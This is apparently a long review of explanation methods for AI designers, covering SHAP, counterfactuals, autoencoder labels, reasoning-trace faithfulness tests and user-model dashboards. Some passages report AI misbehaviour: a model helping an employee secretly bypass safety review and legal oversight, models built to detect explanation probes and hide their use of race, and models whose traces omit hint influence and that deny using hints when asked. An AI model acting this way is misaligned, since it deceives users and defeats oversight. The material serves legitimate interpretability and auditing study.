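A designer who can't judge a tool's output will probably ask an AI expert what users should know. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about the expert's answer. They reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewer asked the clinicians what they would want to know about an AI system that supports medical decisions, and asked the experts what developers should tell clinicians.

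The clinicians wanted to know how to use the system's output in their existing work, while the experts concentrated more on technical characteristics and performance measures. Clinicians also valued systems that gave them new insights suited to their situation. They learned about systems by experimenting with them, much as the designers did with Teachable Machine. An expert's list of facts could therefore be correct and still leave a clinician unsure what to do with a particular result.

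Designers may still need to tell clinicians things they haven't asked about. A clinician with no interest in performance figures may need to know that a system does badly on a certain group of patients. The practitioners in *Questioning the AI* faced the same difficulty and suggested describing likely mistakes in terms of the user's task, which seems a sensible way to serve both groups. In one of their examples, doctors would accept many false alarms from a system that looked for tumours, because missing a tumour could be disastrous. Telling doctors that the developers had made this trade-off would help them decide how to treat an alarm more than an overall accuracy score would.

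The groups were small, and all the participants worked in academic or specialist centres. Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, so the study lacks the views of those who were too busy or uninterested, who may also have the least patience for explanations.

### Designers and language models

The systems in these design studies mostly did one narrow task, such as picking out sentences or classifying photographs. General-purpose language models are harder to understand. Nine participants in *Designerly Understanding* said they or their teams had explored large models such as GPT-3, but none could describe an established way of doing it. The researchers doubted that any fixed documentation would be enough for such models. They wanted tools that let designers test a model with their own examples and see how it behaves on different groups of inputs.

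In *Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View*, Naiseh, Dogan and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of cards to guide user-experience researchers in designing explanations. On one card, for example, they warn that users skim and recommend giving a summary first and details on request. Before showing the cards to human designers, they tried them on language models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama.

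When given the card about skimming, one model explained a loan refusal in a sentence about insufficient income, followed by sections the reader could expand. Another produced a single dense paragraph. The exercise may have helped the team find unclear instructions, but following a card is a different task from designing a product, so the results are weak evidence of how designers would use the cards.

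Another weakness of the loan example is that the paper mentions no lending model whose decision the text was meant to explain, so "insufficient income" could be plausible but not faithful. A designer who asks a chatbot to write an explanation without giving it output from an explanation tool runs the same risk.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are useful for finding things that researchers would not have thought to measure. An experiment on feature attribution would not have revealed that a company's lawyers object to it, or that doctors will ignore anything that interrupts their work. The interviewers also improved the question bank by asking practitioners for their users' questions before showing them the cards. Otherwise, the 24 questions that no existing method answered might never have come up.

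These findings are much less reliable as a measure of how common each question is. The 170 user questions are ones that 20 IBM employees remembered users asking or expected them to ask, and no users took part. At least 17 of the 23 participants in *Designerly Understanding* worked for one large technology company. "Why" questions may well be the most common everywhere, but a company would have to listen to its own users to find out.

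People's accounts of their own understanding are even weaker evidence. The data scientists were confident about charts they had misread. The designers who tried Teachable Machine said accuracy was essential, but their slides showed that they had not reported it. I therefore give more weight to studies in which researchers watched people do tasks, even though the tasks were short and artificial.

What researchers find in interviews also depends on what they are looking for. Mingels and colleagues say that their original study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), assumed that better information would lead clinicians to use AI safely. When they reanalyzed the same interview transcripts using different concepts, they found clinicians who relied on their institutions to vouch for a system and reported little support for dealing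 with its errors, which better explanations alone would not fix.

None of these studies tested whether explanation tools help designers inform users, which would require measuring how well the resulting designs work for end users. Researchers could give some designers a tool's output and others only the model's documentation, ask both groups to design the same screen, and then compare how well the screens help end users predict the model's behaviour and catch its mistakes.

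## How explanation tools work and how faithful their output is

Almost none of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could accurately say what a SHAP score meant. A designer with the same difficulty can tell users something false based on a correct score, so it helps to understand each tool's calculation well enough to know what its output measures.

### Dividing a refusal between income and debt

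SHAP is built on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a loan model, SHAP uses this rule to divide the gap between one applicant's result and the average result among the model's inputs.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of approval using only income and debt. The average estimate is 50%, but an applicant who owes $12,000 gets 20%. SHAP divides the 30-point difference between the two inputs. To do this, it calculates what the model would output on average with only one input available. It hides the debt by keeping the applicant's income, substituting other applicants' debts one after another, and averaging the outputs, which gives 40%. Hiding the income in the same way gives 35%.

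The cost of each input depends on which one SHAP reveals first:

| Order | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 20: −20 |
| Debt first | 35 to 20: −15 | 50 to 35: −15 |
| Average | −12.5 | −17.5 |

Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the results from both. The two scores add up to −30, the whole gap. On its own, income lowers the total by 10 points and debt lowers it by 15. The other 5 points come from having both problems at once, and SHAP splits them equally between income and debt.

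With n inputs, the score for input i is an average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known, and the sum runs over all such sets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

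### Why cutting the debt may not gain 17.5 points

A score of −17.5 next to "debt" compares knowing the applicant's debt with not knowing it. The calculation doesn't include a smaller debt, so the score does not justify a designer telling the applicant, "Cut your debt and gain 17.5 points." Even if the applicant swapped debts with a randomly chosen person and kept the same income, the average gain would be 20 points, from 20% to 40%.

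That 40% is itself an average, and it can hide very different models. Here are two that would both produce it for people with our applicant's income:

| Debt | Share of applicants | Chance under model A | Chance under model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| $5,000 to $9,999 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| $10,000 or more | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | | 40% | 40% |

If models A and B treat people with other incomes identically, SHAP gives our applicant −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debt under both models. But reducing the debt from $12,000 to $9,000 would gain the applicant 40 points under model A and nothing under model B.

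Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers SHAP and any other method whose scores add up to the whole gap between the model's output and a baseline output, and combine in a simple way when two models are added together. If the model could take a wide enough range of forms, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input.

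People can also manipulate attributions. Substituting other people's values into a real case creates artificial cases with combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built models that recognised these artificial cases. One model used race to decide real cases about criminal defendants, but used an irrelevant input whenever it detected an artificial case. Since the explanation tools relied on artificial cases, they often reported the irrelevant input as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A designer whose company buys its model from a supplier could not discover this trick by reading the explanations.

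Bilodeau and colleagues advised deciding exactly what you want to know about the model and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. Researchers have since taken much the same approach to language models.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation program reruns the model on altered applications and reports the smallest change that reaches a chosen target, such as an approval chance of at least 50%. For our applicant, it would report a debt just under $10,000 with model A and just under $5,000 with model B. It can therefore give different results for two models that have identical SHAP explanations, and a colleague can check each result by entering the altered application into the model.

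The designer still has to decide what counts as a small change, because dollars of debt and years at an address have no common scale. There may also be several ways to reach the target. If a higher income would also reach it, then debt was not the only obstacle, and the designer chooses which option the applicant hears about. Unless the designer restricts the options, the program might suggest something useless, such as being ten years younger.

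The mistake most likely to reach users is wording an explanation as a promise. "If your debt had been $9,000, the model would have put your chance at 60%" can be a faithful statement about one application, but "Pay off $3,000 and your chance will be 60%" is a prediction about what will happen after the applicant pays. That prediction could be wrong because paying off the debt might empty a savings account that the model also considers, or because the lender might have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

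Counterfactuals also work for chatbots. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 had to explain an animation script and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

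One fully automated method uses a language model to look for odd behaviour in the target model's responses. The language model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. One investigation examined a model that had helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and traced this to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". The method could be very useful to designers who write such instructions, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

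Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured outcomes more than the investigating model's explanations of them. They expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. A designer would likewise be wise to tell users which edit changed the behaviour before offering any theory about why.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Rerunning a model shows which changes affect its output, but not what happens inside it. To see that, researchers have to interpret the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could use sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

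At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Any one number tends to be involved in many unrelated concepts, so reading it alone reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from it. In its basic form, training minimises

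‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and each fⱼ is an entry in the long list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one concept. Unlike a probe or a trait vector, which picks out one property that researchers have chosen in advance, the autoencoder splits up the whole activation without a list of concepts to look for.

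The features come without names, so another language model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a short label. Researchers score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity in other passages. The label therefore describes what triggers the feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers raise or lower its activity while the original model writes, which is called steering.

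In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a small open model. The autoencoders have roughly 32,000 features at each layer. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", worked well. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and raising its activation changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

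Other labels were wrong in ways that nobody would guess from the label alone. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", apparently because it detected the letters "coff". Lowering the feature made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Another label mentioned wine and coffee, but the feature did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own and did respond to "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. If a designer put that feature on a chatbot's dashboard, users would conclude that the system was focusing on climate change, whatever the conversation was about.

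Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples show that labels can fail badly but not how often they do. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured one kind of failure across many features of a small Gemma model. For each feature, a language model read passages that had activated it and wrote ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored very well, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Differences between the new passages and the originals do not explain these failures. People who judged a sample without knowing where each passage came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

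Most features did well on this test, though it excluded many rare features and those that did not respond to shortened passages. The failures make it hard for a designer to know whether a "harmful request" indicator that stays off means that the request is harmless or that the feature missed a harmful one.

A label can also describe a feature's trigger correctly and still mislead users about its effect. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 features in the same small Gemma model and obtained reliable descriptions of both trigger and effect for 215. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of those 215 features. This includes 63.7% where they had a recognisable link and 7% where the researchers could not establish one.

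| What triggers the feature | What raising it promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same concept |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Linked |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" | Linked |
| "Progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" | No established link |

The 70.7% figure overstates the problem. A shift from tourism to the names of holiday destinations is small, and a language model that helped with the sorting might have put some features in a different category. But the "alone" feature shows how an accurate label can still mislead users. A dashboard that displayed "isolation" beside a gloomy reply would correctly describe what triggered the feature but leave out its push towards harsh language. Designers should test a feature's effect by steering before they present its label as a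 reason for the reply.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace labels with whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method in May 2026. It uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average value of

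‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The finished systems account for about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so both models first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The explanations also get their readable style from Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a language model.

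The formula does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned King Jungjong whenever a passage was about the history of the Korean court. The reconstructor would learn to associate his name with that subject and could rebuild the activation well, even when the passage never mentioned him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly.

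Explanations can contain invented details. When Opus 4.6 received a line of verse about a man grabbing a carrot, the explanation correctly indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", but it also included a quote about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. An explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more often true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

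Independent tests on the versions released for open models found worse results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each claim in the explanations against the passage that produced the activation. In all four released versions, the passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For example, when a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation gave names including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

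Some of the three-quarters of claims that had no support in the passage may still be true, because an activation can represent what the model expects to come next. The invented names are harder to explain this way. The explanations were still informative, since a language model reading only an explanation could pick the passage's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

It is unclear whether more training makes invented claims more common. Anthropic's researchers expected it to reduce them, because removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

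*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which parts of an explanation the reconstructor uses by replacing specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. In one released version, only about 2% of these changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share may be higher, because the test probably misses some claims that do have an effect. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the explanation's content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the general topic.

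*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a person trying to choose the true account of an activation. The reconstructor selected the true account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the true account in a single false claim, it selected the true one only 60.2% of the time. This second test had 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

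These explanations can still give researchers good leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to search for faulty training examples. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming them by independent methods.

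Designers may be less careful because the output is in plain English and looks ready to paste into a product. Users can check the conversation if an explanation mentions a jacket that was never there, but they have no way to check a claim that the chatbot suspected them of lying. Designers can try the method on two open models through Neuronpedia, a free website. Lin and Chanin (2026) also warn there, in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that the explanations can contain made-up claims. Designers whose products run on a closed model would have to ask its developer for the activations.

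### Predicting what a change will do

Users often want to know what would make the system behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help answer that question. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change a particular behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

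None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two models it was studying. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor. The tools' output sometimes revealed something useful, but sometimes left out what was needed or misled the predictor, and these effects cancelled out. Three of the paper's authors work at Anthropic and helped develop its natural language autoencoders, so the result can't be attributed to hostile critics.

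The outputs nearly always mentioned both the concept the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly described the causal link for only 0.6%. Readers will tend to infer the link themselves, as Sevastjanova and El-Assady warned.

The tools have done better in games where researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and ask an AI agent to find it. Anthropic reports that agents with natural language autoencoders found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a tool can help to uncover a hidden theme without showing which change to a prompt would alter a reply. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also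 reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

### Testing reasoning traces with planted hints

A reasoning trace requires no extra tool, and some products already show it to users. To test whether it is faithful, researchers plant a hint that they know will influence some answers, then check whether its use appears in the trace.

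The version in *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly. The researchers ask each question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. They count only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch. The score is the percentage of those cases where the trace mentions the hint's influence. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint's influence, the score is 25%.

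Claude 3.7 Sonnet got that score in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint to test 12 models with public weights, and scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to reasoning traces in general, and a designer needs a score for the particular model in the product.

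Scores also depend on the hint. Across the 12 models, traces acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that relied on agreeing with someone's opinion and 35.5% of those that relied on staying consistent with an earlier answer. An earlier study that Young cites found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring method matters too, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

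Whether the product shows users the reasoning trace or only the final answer may matter even more. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. Another possible explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a designer who shows only the answer may remove the sentence that would have warned the user.

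Traces are more informative when a model has to do some work to use a hint. A model can copy a planted answer without mentioning it, but if the hint requires a calculation, that calculation is likely to appear in the trace. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found this pattern across eleven models. The finding suggests that a trace is more trustworthy for a long budget calculation than for a quick judgement about whether an applicant seems reliable.

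Even when there is no hidden hint, a model's reasoning trace may not show when or how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Asking the model afterwards is not reliable either, since *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a study in which models denied relying on hints when asked directly.

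Training may help models describe their own behaviour more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, using experiments in which the answer was known. The models also improved on new kinds of prompt and on planted hints, neither of which was in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker, mixed results. A chatbot might therefore learn to answer "Would you have said this if I were older?" more reliably than "Why did you say this?"

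A hint test can only detect influences that someone thought to plant. A trace that mentions using an expert's opinion may still omit the influence of the user's name or postcode. A designer who is worried about postcodes should run the same request many times with different postcodes and compare the answers.

### What a designer can tell a user

For each tool, some statements stay close to what it measured, while others that sound similar go well beyond it.

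| Tool | Statement it can support | Statement it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Compared with other applicants, your debt lowered your result more than your income did." | "Cut your debt and gain 17.5 points." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With a debt of $9,000 and nothing else changed, the model would have put your chance at 60%." | "Pay off $3,000 and your chance will be 60%." |
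| Sparse autoencoder | "This indicator usually responds to text like these examples." | "The chatbot said this because it was thinking about coffee." |
| Natural language autoencoder | "Our team is checking whether the chatbot tends to assume that users are beginners." | "The chatbot thought you were a beginner." |
| Reasoning trace | "The model wrote this before it answered." | "These are all the reasons for the answer." |

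Even the supported statements need some checking. The attribution needs a named comparison group, and the sparse autoencoder's examples should include passages that the labelling model never read. The statement about the natural language autoencoder is about the team's work because the method's record does not justify telling users anything specific about their own conversations.

A designer can often turn a weak lead into a better-supported statement by running an experiment. Suppose an activation tool suggests that a chatbot treats people who ask short questions as beginners. The designer could send short and long versions of the same questions, 30 times each, and compare the replies. If the short versions consistently get simpler answers, the product can tell users, "Short questions tend to get simpler answers, so say if you want more detail." This advice would hold even if the tool was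 wrong about the cause.

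## Prototypes that show users a chatbot's internal state

Two research groups have built chatbots that show readings of their activations directly to users, instead of relying on a designer to run experiments and write up the results. TalkTuner, from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard, shows what the model has inferred about its user. Neural Transparency, from the MIT Media Lab, shows which personality traits a chatbot is likely to have. Both groups tried their displays on people, which Viégas and Wattenberg had not yet done when they first argued for dashboards.

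### How TalkTuner reads its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype built on Llama 2 Chat 13B. The researchers used this open model from Meta because they needed access to the activations. The display shows the model's top guess for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage, or "unknown" until the conversation contains a clue.

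Each reading comes from a linear probe. Every layer of this model represents the current token as 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x values are the activations, the θ values are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for, say, conversations with older adults and low for all others. Each of the four age groups, two genders, three education levels and three social classes has its own probe. A weighted sum can't perform complicated computation, so a probe works only if the activations already hold the information in a simple form.

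Training the probes requires conversations with users whose attributes are known. The researchers could not find real conversations labelled with age or income, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play 13,900 of them, with instructions such as to make the human user male and have the conversation reflect this. GPT-4 then classified the users from the text, and its labels matched the assigned ones in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

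TalkTuner takes a reading by adding an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applying the probe to the activations at the last word. The reading therefore shows what the model would guess when prompted to, which may differ from what influences its ordinary replies. Asking the chatbot directly worked less well. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations, and the best of three ways of asking was right 60% to 86% of the time, depending on the attribute.

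The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on role-played conversations held back from training. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the wording. But Garg got similar accuracy from the wording alone, and later layers may only make clues in the text easier for a weighted sum to use. The accuracy of Garg's text classifier fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's, so some of its success probably came from phrasing particular to one model.

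Chen and colleagues applied the gender probe to comments by 3,044 Reddit users, and its accuracy, averaged over men and women, was 85%. This is respectable, since real people don't write to reveal personal details such as their age or income, and the probe had not been trained on human writing. However, the wording of the comments might also explain the accuracy.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found a much larger drop with another kind of artificial data. With Llama 3.1, probes trained on prompts that opened with a planted cue about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes, because on natural conversations they were scored against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, not a planted label. TalkTuner's conversations are also longer and more varied than a one-line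 cue. Still, the result is good reason to discount accuracy figures from conversations written to reveal the answer.

### Changing the activations to change the answer

TalkTuner users can also correct the display. Clicking an arrow might pin gender at 100% male, after which the chatbot writes its answer again. To do this, the software adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model is writing:

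x′ = x + Nθ

N is the strength of the push, and θ is now the weights of a second set of probes, called control probes. These are trained on activations from the end of the user's message, just before the model answers, rather than from an added sentence about the user. TalkTuner applies the push in ten layers for every new token.

To test the method, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, pushed in opposite directions (towards female and towards male, for example). GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the user it was meant for. Guessing would have been right half the time.

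| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: successful pushes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: successful pushes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at identifying the user's attributes but better at changing the chatbot's answers. Some of the changes were unwelcome. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its internal state was shifted towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. Shifting the state towards less education made the chatbot describe DNA as "a special book", and stronger shifts towards high socioeconomic status made it recommend more expensive cars and apartments.

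This is better evidence of a user model than the accuracy figures, but the researchers had chosen questions that were likely to be sensitive to the attribute, and an intervention strength that had worked on a few trial questions. The result shows that the model can use these directions when pushed along them, but not how much they matter in an ordinary conversation.

Steering the model on one attribute may also change its guesses about others. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents each attribute independently. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* tested this assumption with its own method on a different model, and found that steering changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, but also 37% of its answers about other attributes. If TalkTuner behaves similarly, a user who pins the gender to "male" might also change the model's guess about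 their education without having any reason to suspect it.

### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers. Each participant asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls, thinking aloud as they went. The researchers call TalkTuner a "design probe", a working prototype meant to prompt reactions and ideas, so they didn't set out to measure whether the display helped people make better decisions.

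After six turns of conversation, the readings matched what participants had said about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight of the 19 participants were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. But all 19 had a degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women, so a display that always read "adult, female, college" would have been right at least 82% of the time across the whole group. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some conversations were shorter than six turns, but 78% is no evidence that the probes could tell these people apart.

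Over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Accuracy kept improving for men as they talked, but barely improved for women. Of the six women whose conversations went beyond four turns, the dashboard identified three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned enjoying the outdoors, and the third had said she didn't own any dresses. For two of them, it also showed their education as ending before high school.

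Chen and colleagues acknowledge that six women are too few to establish a difference between the sexes, but the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that participants raised the same concern about probes in general at a 2025 workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg presented the prototype. The model's starting assumption about users may also contribute to the mistakes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found that its three newer models all represented their average user as male, though without much confidence.

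Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male than when they set it to female. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her own profile.

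Chen and colleagues had not anticipated the shortened holiday, which is a good argument for letting ordinary people explore a model. But such discoveries only suggest where to look for bias in the everyday chatbot. The controls may change the activations more than a normal conversation would, and a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give a different answer by chance.

Many participants liked the dashboard, and they were more willing to use it in future than the plain chatbot. They rated their wish to see the readings at 6.1 out of 7. But five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was inferring their demographics, and seven worried about privacy. Wrong readings left one woman a little offended at not being understood, and a man pointed out that a wrong guess about gender could reinforce teasing that someone already gets from friends. Another participant thought that poorer users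 might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". The woman who had felt offended still said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see it.

### Wrong about the person, right about the model

The chatbot kept recommending feminine clothes to one man who had never stated his gender. "It's actually suggesting dresses," he said. The dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the dashboard's reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behavior.

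These readings may be the most useful, because they tell users about a mistake they can correct. They count as failures in the 78% figure, which measures whether readings match the person, but a faithful reading has to match the model.

| | The reply fits the reading | The reply doesn't fit the reading |
|---|---|---|
| **The reading is right about the user** | The model seems to have understood who is asking | The reading may have no bearing on this reply |
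| **The reading is wrong about the user** | The user has found a mistake in the model and can correct it | The probe itself may be wrong |

Users can easily tell which row they are in because they know their own age and gender. The column is harder to judge because most replies would suit many different people. Chen and colleagues didn't count how often the replies fitted the readings, so the study doesn't show how faithful the display was.

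*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* raises a related problem with training. A dashboard needs to show who the model takes the user to be, but no outside record of that exists. TalkTuner's probes learned from the attributes assigned to the role-players. If the model mistook a female character for a man, training would still have pushed the probe to read "female", hiding the kind of mistake a dashboard should reveal. The paper instead proposes training on the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. This aims at the model's view of the user, as a dashboard requires, although its researchers acknowledge that the answers may depend on how the questions are asked.

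A reading that fits the reply may not have caused it. Something in the man's messages might have separately led to both the dresses and the "female" reading. He could check by pinning the display to "male" and seeing whether the dresses disappeared. This is an advantage over a display that people can only watch, but the test is imperfect because the control uses different weights from the reading. The reading probes also changed 80% to 93% of answers as intended when the researchers used them for steering, which is mildly reassuring.

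Ten of the 19 participants based their trust in the chatbot on whether it had correctly guessed their characteristics. Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, but it isn't calibrated reliance, because a chatbot that correctly guesses a user's age can still recommend a hotel that closed last year. The man who was offered dresses had good reason to trust the dashboard more and the chatbot less.

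### How Neural Transparency scores a chatbot's personality

Whereas TalkTuner displays a model of the user, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a tool that displays something closer to what Viégas and Wattenberg call the system model. It is for people who create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. The tool predicts the chatbot's personality from the prompt, so the writer can fix problems before anyone talks to the chatbot.

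The predictions rely on trait vectors. For empathy, the researchers had a language model write five pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. They also had it write 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, responded to every situation under every instruction, which produced 400 responses. After discarding those that did not show the intended trait, the researchers averaged the activations for each side and subtracted:

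v = (mean activation when told to be empathetic) − (mean activation when told to be detached)

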